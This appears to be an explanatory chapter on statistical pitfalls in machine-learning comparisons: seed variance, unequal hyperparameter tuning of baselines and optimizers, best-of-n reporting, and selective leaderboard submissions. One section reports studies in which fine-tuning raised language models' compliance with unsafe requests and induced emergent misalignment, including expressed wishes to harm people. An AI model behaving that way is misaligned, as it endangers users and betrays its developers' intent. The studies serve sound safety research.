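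All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "))((())(", which have equal numbers of each symbol but in an invalid order. Some networks rejected most of these strings and others accepted nearly all of them. Among networks with two or three layers, which rule a network followed depended on its hyperparameters and seed. A larger test set of the original kind would not reveal the difference, because both rules give the right answers on those strings.

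### Certified robustness

Properties other than accuracy can also vary between seeds. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change of up to ε per pixel would alter the label. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried to certify each one on the same 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

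If errors on different images are independent, testing on only 100 images can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so these networks did differ. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on each half was at least 0.966. They consider it very unlikely that Jordan's finding about accuracy extends to certified robustness, and the MNIST results support that view.

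But the contrast with accuracy is less extreme than it looks. Le and Cao stopped training each network once its accuracy reached 99.4%, which by itself keeps the accuracies close. The certified share also falls steeply with ε, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Near the middle of that range, a small difference in how much change two networks tolerate produces a large difference in their certified shares.

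On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, and the correlation between the halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. For most values of ε, however, the standard deviation was only 5 or 6 points, little more than chance could produce with 100 images. The low correlations may therefore be due to the small number of images in each half.

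Le and Cao also list 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points, all without confidence intervals. Their results are a good reason to ask for repeated runs. But Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the 11 papers train networks to be robust, and the robustness of those networks may vary less or more between seeds.

### Safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models on each of two general instruction datasets, using five seeds, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fine-tuned for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and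 82% with another.

The 9-point range is weaker evidence of a real difference between the models than it seems. A score based on 440 requests has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so five equally safe models could span 4 or 5 points by chance. The range was also the widest among about 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and sampling setting. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, whichever seed was used. Sampling answers more randomly had a smaller effect. It increased the average harmfulness of one of the two models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single seed might have concluded the opposite.

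Emergent misalignment is a related effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model behave badly on unrelated matters. It may, for instance, express a wish to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had a further model rate both copies' answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. They repeated this with a second seed for all but one model. Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with one:

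| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

A researcher using only the first seed would have found emergent misalignment in two of 12 models, compared with five of 11 using only the second. This difference does not prove that the seed determines whether a model becomes misaligned, because all three models with inconsistent results changed in the same direction with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B only just missed the threshold with the first seed, and judging by the p-values, the two results for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base differ by less than one standard error.

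Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears, and the right moment can also depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%.

Yes-or-no verdicts like "misaligned" make seeds look more different than they are, because a small change near the threshold reverses the verdict. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured this by evaluating each of 60 agents several times after training them to find an object in a small grid world. Randomness in the evaluation accounted for 76% of the variance between seeds in whether an agent was judged to have "acquired" the task. Detecting a 10-point difference between two methods would take about ten seeds per method using the final success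 rate, and about a hundred using the verdict.

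## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

Neither more runs nor more test images can correct the bias against a baseline that runs with poor settings.

### How tuning can reverse a ranking

Suppose the researcher with the image classifiers trains both methods at five learning rates, with so many runs and test images that noise is negligible. The average accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
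|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| Method B | 89.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 91.2 |

If the learning rate is very low, training ends before the network has learned all it could, and if it is very high, the updates overshoot. The best rate is 0.01 for method A and 0.03 for method B, and at those rates B is better by 0.3 points. But if a researcher tunes only A and uses a rate of 0.003 from an old paper for B, A leads by 1.2 points.

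A comparison that gives both methods the same learning rate can still be unfair, because the choice of rate determines which method wins. A leads by 0.9 points at 0.001, and B leads by 2.5 points at 0.1. At 0.01, A leads by 0.3 points because 0.01 is A's best rate but only a third of B's best rate.

Researchers can produce a weak baseline without intending to. They adjust a new method's settings throughout its development, but often run the baseline with the settings from its original paper or the defaults of a software library. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) adds that tuning by hand is unreliable because people may be better at choosing settings for methods they know, and may have an interest in the success of methods they prefer. The paper used random search for every method instead.

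### Three fields in which tuning changed the ranking

By 2017, newer designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that reads text one word at a time. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared it with two of them, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by automated search. An automatic tuner chose six or seven hyperparameters for each design, and all designs had the same number of weights. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the results were:

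| Design | Earlier published perplexity (weights) | After tuning (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Tuning lowered its perplexity by 10.7 points and that of the newer Recurrent Highway Network by only 3.2, probably because the newer network's inventors had already tuned it well. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but another group working at the same time reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size. Retraining with new seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable.

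On their second dataset, Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM scored 65.9 (lower is better) with settings tuned on that dataset and 76.3 with settings tuned on Penn Treebank. NAS scored 69.8 and the Recurrent Highway Network scored 75.6. With the Penn Treebank settings, the LSTM would have ranked last of the three instead of first. On a third dataset, the LSTM did not beat the best published Recurrent Highway Network, which had trained for about ten times as long.

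In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They used four datasets and nearly the same architecture for every variant. For each variant and dataset, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings and retrained with the best one 50 times. The settings suggested by the variants' inventors were not good enough to replace this search.

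No variant had the best FID on every dataset. WGAN GP had the best on celebrity faces (30.0) but the worst of the seven on handwritten digits (20.3, compared with 6.7 for the best). Lucic and colleagues concluded that no variant consistently outperformed a version from the original 2014 GAN paper, and that reported improvements may be due more to computing budgets than to better algorithms. However, WGAN had a lower average FID than the 2014 version on all four datasets, by only 0.1 on digits but by 13.7 on faces. The study is good evidence that rankings depend on the dataset and the tuning, but weaker evidence that the variants are equally good.

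Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same kind close together. Papers in this field often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the old methods' low scores to what seems to be a single paper from 2016. One old method, the contrastive loss, learns from pairs of images, but that paper used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. It also set the margin of another old method, the triplet loss, to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the old methods again.

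Musgrave and colleagues tuned 13 loss functions with 50 rounds of automatic search each, using the same network and validation data kept apart from the test data. They then ran each one ten times with its best settings. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind:

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
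| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The newer methods gain three or four points on two datasets and none on the third. Settings were only part of the problem, because one widely cited paper from 2017 also used a stronger starting network than its competitors did. Without any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on the bird dataset, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network.

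### How the range of the search decides a ranking

Even a study that tunes every method can favour one of them through its search space, meaning the hyperparameters it varies and the range it allows for each. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, demonstrated this with optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of the weights. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight against its gradient. Momentum also adds part of the previous step. Adam divides a running average of the gradients, m, by a measure of their usual size:

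new w = w − α × m/(√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and v is a running average of the squared gradients. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and most researchers leave it at its default, typically 0.00000001. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and the step is about (α/ε) × m, which is momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. Momentum becomes SGD when the share of the previous step is zero.

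Perfectly tuned Adam therefore cannot do worse than perfectly tuned momentum, and momentum cannot do worse than SGD. Choi and colleagues repeated parts of two well-known studies that had found otherwise, changing only the search space. In the first, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a higher test error with Adam than with SGD when they tuned only the initial learning rate. Once they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers had nearly the same error. In the second, which trained a language model on *War and Peace*, SGD was slightly ahead when only the learning rate varied. With all hyperparameters tuned, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD third.

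The best ε differed by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. The highest ImageNet accuracy in the study, 77.1%, came from NAdam, a relative of Adam, with ε set to 9,475. With ε that large, NAdam probably behaves much like an ordinary form of momentum. The result shows that a general optimizer can match a simpler one, but not that Adam's rescaling of the gradients helped on that task. On another language task, however, Adam was clearly faster than momentum, reaching the target error in 60% of the steps.

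Earlier studies had tried to be fair by searching the same ranges for every optimizer. Choi and colleagues object that hyperparameters with the same name can have different effects, or even different units, in different optimizers. They chose a separate range for each optimizer after preliminary runs, and checked that the best settings were not at the edge of the range. They admit that nobody can measure the effort behind such choices, because first guesses draw on years of experience with some methods and little with others.

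### Ten optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW

AdamW, a version of Adam, is the standard optimizer for language models. It adds weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten of these replacements in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in 2025).

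Several papers on new optimizers took the settings for their baseline, AdamW, from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in this recipe, a model with 100 million weights reached the same loss up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have appeared twice as fast as the usual baseline without being any better than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

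The main experiments used models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. The amount of text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. For the smaller models, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent:

1. Start from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper.
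2. Vary one hyperparameter over a fixed list of values and hold the others constant.
3. Keep a new value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Go on to the next hyperparameter, and repeat the whole cycle until nothing improves.

In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then lowered it to 3.263. After six such searches per optimizer, the researchers continued to tune only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of text. For the 1.2-billion-weight models, they predicted the best settings from a formula fitted to the smaller models.

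To measure speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses and calculated how much text AdamW would need to match each rival. Small tuning errors strongly affect this calculation because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, illustrate this with a loss proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to a change of about 2%/0.05, or 40%, in computing. A baseline whose loss is 2% too high because of its learning rate could make a rival look 1.4 times as fast.

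No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of updating each weight separately. Their speedup was largest for the smallest model and fell to about 1.3 times for the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, these optimizers no longer improved results on other tasks. With the most training text, the average score over ten language tests was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon. The paper that introduced Soap used a separately tuned baseline and claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, the claim closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This supports their view that weak baselines caused much of the exaggeration elsewhere.

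The best settings differed widely even between similar optimizers. AdamW and Lion both update each weight separately, but the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. For the model with 520 million weights, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over another optimizer, Mars.

Rankings also changed during training. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once during this phase. A high weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too early. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs. The ranking also depended on the length of the run. Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of text but fell behind Soap and another optimizer, Kron, at eight times.

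Coordinate descent can miss good settings when two hyperparameters interact. In the follow-up *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain that learning rate and weight decay act mainly through their product. If a higher learning rate helps only with a lower weight decay, a search that changes one at a time may never find the improvement. The threshold of 0.003 is also small. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing the seeds alone produced a standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss. That was a different experiment, but some of the changes that Wen and colleagues accepted may have seemed better only by chance.

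### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar study at about the same time. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights, using about 30,000 GPU hours, and varied the batch size and the length of training. They agreed with Wen and colleagues that weight decay is essential and that the learning rate should end close to zero. But at 720 million weights their two best optimizers were AdEMAMix and Mars, clearly ahead of Muon and Soap.

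Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so part of the disagreement is only apparent. But the results do contradict each other on whether Mars or Muon ranks higher. Wen and colleagues suggest two causes.

The first is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars are both designed to reduce this noise, so small batches might favor them. This explanation does not fit Mars well, because Semenov and colleagues found that it did poorly with small batches and much better with large ones, coming second at 720 million weights with a batch of a million tokens.

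The second suggested cause is tuning. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for their 520-million-weight models were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their largest models, and for some optimizers they reused the rate from smaller models without rechecking it. Their own results make this explanation plausible. Of the five learning rates they tried on a small model, the highest, 0.002, worked best for Soap and their better version of Muon. By the rule of Choi and colleagues, this is a sign that they should have tried higher rates.

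They also tested two versions of Muon. The original had a separate learning rate for the matrices but no weight decay on them, and the other had weight decay throughout but a single learning rate. Wen and colleagues used weight decay and tuned the two learning rates separately, which improved Muon's results. Nobody has yet varied these details one at a time, so it isn't known how much of the disagreement each explains.

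Semenov and colleagues also reversed an earlier paper's ranking by changing the training settings. That paper had found Soap better than AdamW with settings from a popular software package, which included a very low weight decay, a learning rate that ended at 10% of its peak and an extra term in the loss. When Semenov and colleagues raised the weight decay, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak and removed the extra term, AdamW beat Soap on a model with 583 million weights.

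### Does the advantage shrink in larger models?

Qiu and colleagues challenged the finding that the speedup falls to 1.1. They tuned AdamW, Muon, Soap and Shampoo (an older matrix-based optimizer) on a model with 190 million weights, then adjusted the settings for larger models using a rule derived for each optimizer. The three matrix-based optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When Qiu and colleagues instead adjusted Muon's settings using a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1.

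Poorly chosen settings could thus produce the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They used a full search to check the formula that predicted settings for their 1.2-billion-weight models, but only for AdamW. The predicted AdamW settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but those for Muon and Soap may have been further off. Qiu and colleagues halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on larger models and found no improvement. But the two studies also used different texts and batch sizes, so this does not prove that tuning explains the whole difference between their results.

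In their follow-up, Wen and colleagues also point to settings as a cause, specifically constant weight decay. They replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more text to match Muon with Hyperball, compared with about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. Because AdamW did not use Hyperball, the larger figure reflects a difference in both the optimizer and the rule. Hyperball also helped Adam on a public speed test, where Adam with Hyperball reached a lower loss in 4,875 steps than AdamW did in 5,625. Another comparison, at 8 billion weights, favoured Muon with Hyperball, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

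*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rates of both optimizers separately for each model size and amount of training text. Muon still reached a lower loss, by 0.03 to 0.20 for models with 60 million weights. Together, the studies leave little doubt that Muon beats a tuned AdamW in small models, but they do not settle how large its advantage is in models with many billions of weights, where a full search takes too much compute.

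### Why the same learning rate means different things

With the formulas in the follow-up by Wen and colleagues, we can compare the step sizes of AdamW and Muon in the simplified case where gradients are pure noise. In a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights with the usual momentum setting, AdamW changes a typical weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate, and Muon changes it by 1/√1,024, or about 0.03 times the learning rate. At the same learning rate, AdamW's steps are about seven times as large. The separately tuned learning rates in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* differ by a similar factor. For models with 300 and 600 million weights, they were most often 0.0025 for AdamW and 0.014 for Muon.

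Some researchers avoid a second hyperparameter search by rescaling one optimizer's steps. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) multiplies Muon's updates so that their typical size matches AdamW's, and reuses the learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. This puts the two optimizers' learning rates on the same scale, but steps of equal size need not be equally good for both, and Qiu and colleagues found that the best rate still changes as models become wider. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* first tested a rival optimizer, AdaMuon, with the learning rate and scaling rule used for Muon. AdaMuon did worse than it could with those settings, so the paper ran a separate search for it.

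### Sensitivity as a property of a method

A method that needs careful tuning may still be the best choice for a company that can afford it, and a poor choice for a student with one GPU. Two invented methods, each with two possible settings, show how the answer can depend on the user:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method C, setting 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Method C, setting 2 | 78 | 90 | 84 |
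| Method D, setting 1 | 88 | 86 | 87 |
| Method D, setting 2 | 85 | 88 | 86.5 |

A user who tunes for each task gets 90 on both with C and 88 on both with D. A user who wants one setting for everything gets an average of 85 with C and 87 with D. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this difference into a measure:

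sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each task − average score with the best single setting

Method C has a sensitivity of 5 points and method D has a sensitivity of 1 point. The researchers put the scores of different tasks on a common scale before averaging them. They applied the measure to variants of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that some apparent improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning.

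Sensitivity to a single hyperparameter is easier to measure. In the learning-rate test by Semenov and colleagues, Mars performed almost equally well at all five rates, while Lion and two other optimizers failed to train at the highest one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that Muon's best learning rate changed with the width of the network, but that its loss curve was so flat that a wrong rate raised the loss only slightly. For the LSTM, Melis and colleagues varied all the settings within a narrow range around the best ones, and most combinations stayed within 3 perplexity points of the best result. Three points is twice the gap between the tuned LSTM and NAS on Penn Treebank, so slightly worse settings could have reversed their order.

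The AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms by the time they need to reach a target score on fixed hardware, makes tuning part of the contest. Entrants choose between two sets of rules. Under the first, they submit an algorithm and a search space, which must be the same for every task. The organisers draw five settings from it, use the best one for each task and repeat the procedure five times. A wide search space risks five poor draws, while a narrow one may exclude the best setting for some tasks. Under the second set of rules, the algorithm has to find its own settings during training and gets three times as long to reach the target.

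In the first competition, a version of Shampoo won under the rules with outside tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW won under the rules without it. The competition also confirmed that matrix-based optimizers can be faster than AdamW, as Wen and colleagues note.

### What a fair protocol fixes

A fair comparison requires a suitable search space for each method. The baseline's search has to include the hyperparameters that matter most for it, such as Adam's ε in some tasks. If the best setting lies at the edge of a range, the researcher should extend the range and search again. A paper should report the ranges as well as the final settings, so that readers can judge whether the baseline was tuned fairly.

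The number of trials should be equal too, since a worse method with many trials can beat a better one with few. Equal numbers favour methods with fewer hyperparameters, which Lucic and colleagues consider fair because users also have to tune the extra ones. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters has 15,625 combinations, so most studies use random or automatic search. Melis and colleagues found their best four-layer LSTM in about 1,500 trials with an automatic tuner. Far fewer can be enough once the search ranges are good. Choi and colleagues found that about 20 trials often gave nearly the same result as their full budgets of up to 100. The trials that inventors ran while developing their method are harder to equalise, and few papers count them. Starting a new search for both methods after the design is final removes some of the advantage those trials gave, although the design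 itself may already suit the dataset.

Two methods given the same number of tuning trials can still use different amounts of computing. Ranganath (2026) points out in *Navigating LLM Valley* that an optimizer can need less text but more time per step, or save memory but need more text. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by the amount of text they needed, because good software can keep the extra time per step of matrix-based optimizers below 10%. But when the speedup is only 1.1, 10% more time per step would cancel the whole gain. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to compare methods on text, steps, time or memory, and give both methods the same amount of whichever they choose.

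Researchers also have to select the winning setting for both methods by the same rule, which specifies the measure, the validation data and when in training to take the score. Musgrave and colleagues found that most papers on metric learning had no validation set and chose both settings and stopping points by the test score. If researchers do this only for the new method, its score gains from noise in the test set as well as from better settings.

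When a full search would take too much compute, a researcher can at least test whether an untuned setting could explain the result. Muon uses a second learning rate for some of its weights. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* copied this rate from AdamW, then varied it in small models from half to almost three times the copied value. The best loss changed by at most 0.021, less than Muon's smallest lead over AdamW, which was 0.03. A similar test on the baseline's learning rate needs only a few extra runs. If halving or doubling that rate closes the gap, the gap reflects the learning rate rather than the method.

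## Reporting the best of many runs

Extra trials may find better settings for a method, and they also give it more chances of a lucky score. The second effect occurs even without tuning, and its size depends on the number of trials.

### How far the best score lies above the average

Suppose a single run scores below v with probability F(v). If the runs are independent, all n of them score below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, so this is also the probability that the best one does. When the scores follow a bell curve, the best run exceeds the method's true average by these amounts:

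| Number of runs | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

In the earlier table of ten runs, method A had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The best of five such runs should be about 0.41 points above the average, and A's best run was 0.4 points above.

Now suppose two methods are identical, with the same standard deviation of 0.35 points, but one gets ten runs and the other two. Their expected best scores are 0.54 and 0.20 points above the common average, so the first method appears to lead by 0.34 points on average. Each of the twelve runs is equally likely to be the best, and ten belong to the first method, so it wins five times out of six.

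Comparing best runs can be unfair even when both methods get the same number of runs. If two methods have the same mean score but standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.70 points, the more variable method's best of ten runs will beat the other's by about 0.54 points on average.

These figures assume independent scores. Candidates that fail on mostly the same test examples have correlated scores. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

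The same arithmetic applies to anything a researcher can try more than once:

- **Seeds.** In stable training, as Jordan found, the winning seed is hardly better than the others on new images.
- **Checkpoints.** A researcher who tests the network after every epoch and reports the best result has picked from dozens of scores, though neighbouring checkpoints are highly correlated.
- **Prompts.** If ten wordings are equally good but their scores vary independently by 2 points, the best one will look 3 points better than average.
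- **Model variants.** A company may train many versions of a language model and publish the score of one.
- **Datasets.** If two methods are equally good, a researcher who tries them on ten datasets has about a 95% chance of finding at least three on which the new one leads.

### Choosing on validation data and choosing on test data

Choosing the best of many runs is a normal part of building a model, and it does not inflate the final score if the researcher chooses on the validation set and then scores the winner once on the test set. The winner's validation score is too high, but its test score is not, because the test images did not influence the choice. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set stops being a true test set once information from it has reached the modeller. It suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after use.

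The chosen model may still not be the best candidate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of the tuning runs it analysed, the search moved to a setting with a better validation score but worse performance on new data.

Many researchers choose a model and report its score on the same data, partly because some benchmark organisers withhold the official test labels. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) give several examples in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. The developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same examples. PyTorch's official training example also selects checkpoints using the images that serve as ImageNet's test set.

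Fregonara and colleagues measured how much choosing settings on the test set inflates reported accuracy, using eight networks on each of five tasks. For each network, they split the data at random, trained with 30 random settings and noted which setting scored highest on the validation set and which scored highest on the test set. They repeated this 30 times, training 36,000 models in all. Choosing the setting on the test set rather than the validation set raised the average reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller language dataset.

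When one network's result was chosen on the test set and its rivals' results on the validation set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. When every network's result was chosen on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts. Only two networks then overtook a rival, and both had trailed by 0.3 points or less.

This result applies to averages over 30 searches, while a paper usually reports only one. Within a single search, choosing on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of networks on average. But two separate searches that both used validation data ordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently. Every network also had 30 trials, so the experiment did not test what happens when one method gets ten trials and another gets two.

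### The expected-best-validation curve

A paper that reports only the best score doesn't show how many trials produced it. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number the researcher ran. The calculation needs no extra training.

The researcher sorts the B scores from a random search, from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The share of scores no higher than vᵢ is i/B, which serves as an estimate of F(vᵢ). By the rule for the maximum, the best of n trials is no higher than vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The probability that it is exactly vᵢ is this number minus the corresponding one for the next lower score, so

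expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had used the same reasoning for the best of n runs.

In an invented example, four trials of a steady method score 88, 89, 90 and 91, and four trials of a variable one score 70, 80, 90 and 95. The last two columns use a later correction to the formula:

| Trials | Steady | Variable | Steady, corrected | Variable, corrected |
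|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

The steady method is better for a user who can run only one trial, and the variable method is better for a user who can run three. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real methods. They ran 50 trials each of a simple linear method (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the network did with more. The best way to use ELMo, a pretrained language model, also changed with the computing time available. Keeping its weights fixed was best with between about six hours and a day, while fine-tuning them was better with ten days.

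The corrected columns come from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so it can count one trial twice, and its estimates are too low on average. The correction averages the best score over every set of n different trials. Tang and colleagues also showed that bootstrap intervals around the original estimate are unreliable. With 50 trials, nominal 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

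In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compared the original formula with the unbiased one by repeatedly drawing 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones. The unbiased formula picked the wrong model more often because its estimates varied more, so they still recommend the original.

The choice of formula matters less than the number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials each. Whether one classifier ever overtook the other depended on the sample, whichever formula they used. They therefore developed confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability. With 48 trials per model, the bands were narrow enough to show that the language model DeBERTaV3 beat its predecessor at every budget.

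Even a precise curve describes validation scores, and the best of these is partly due to luck. A method whose scores vary more between seeds will have a steeper curve even if its settings are no better. The curve accounts fairly for tuning effort, but the final comparison still needs separate test data.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores. A language model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

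*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

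They also submitted models themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They used a simulation to estimate the gain from many variants, but their figures conflict: about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

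LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any company may test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. They attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes finding a variant that is really better, which is a proper use of a benchmark, with finding one that got a lucky score.

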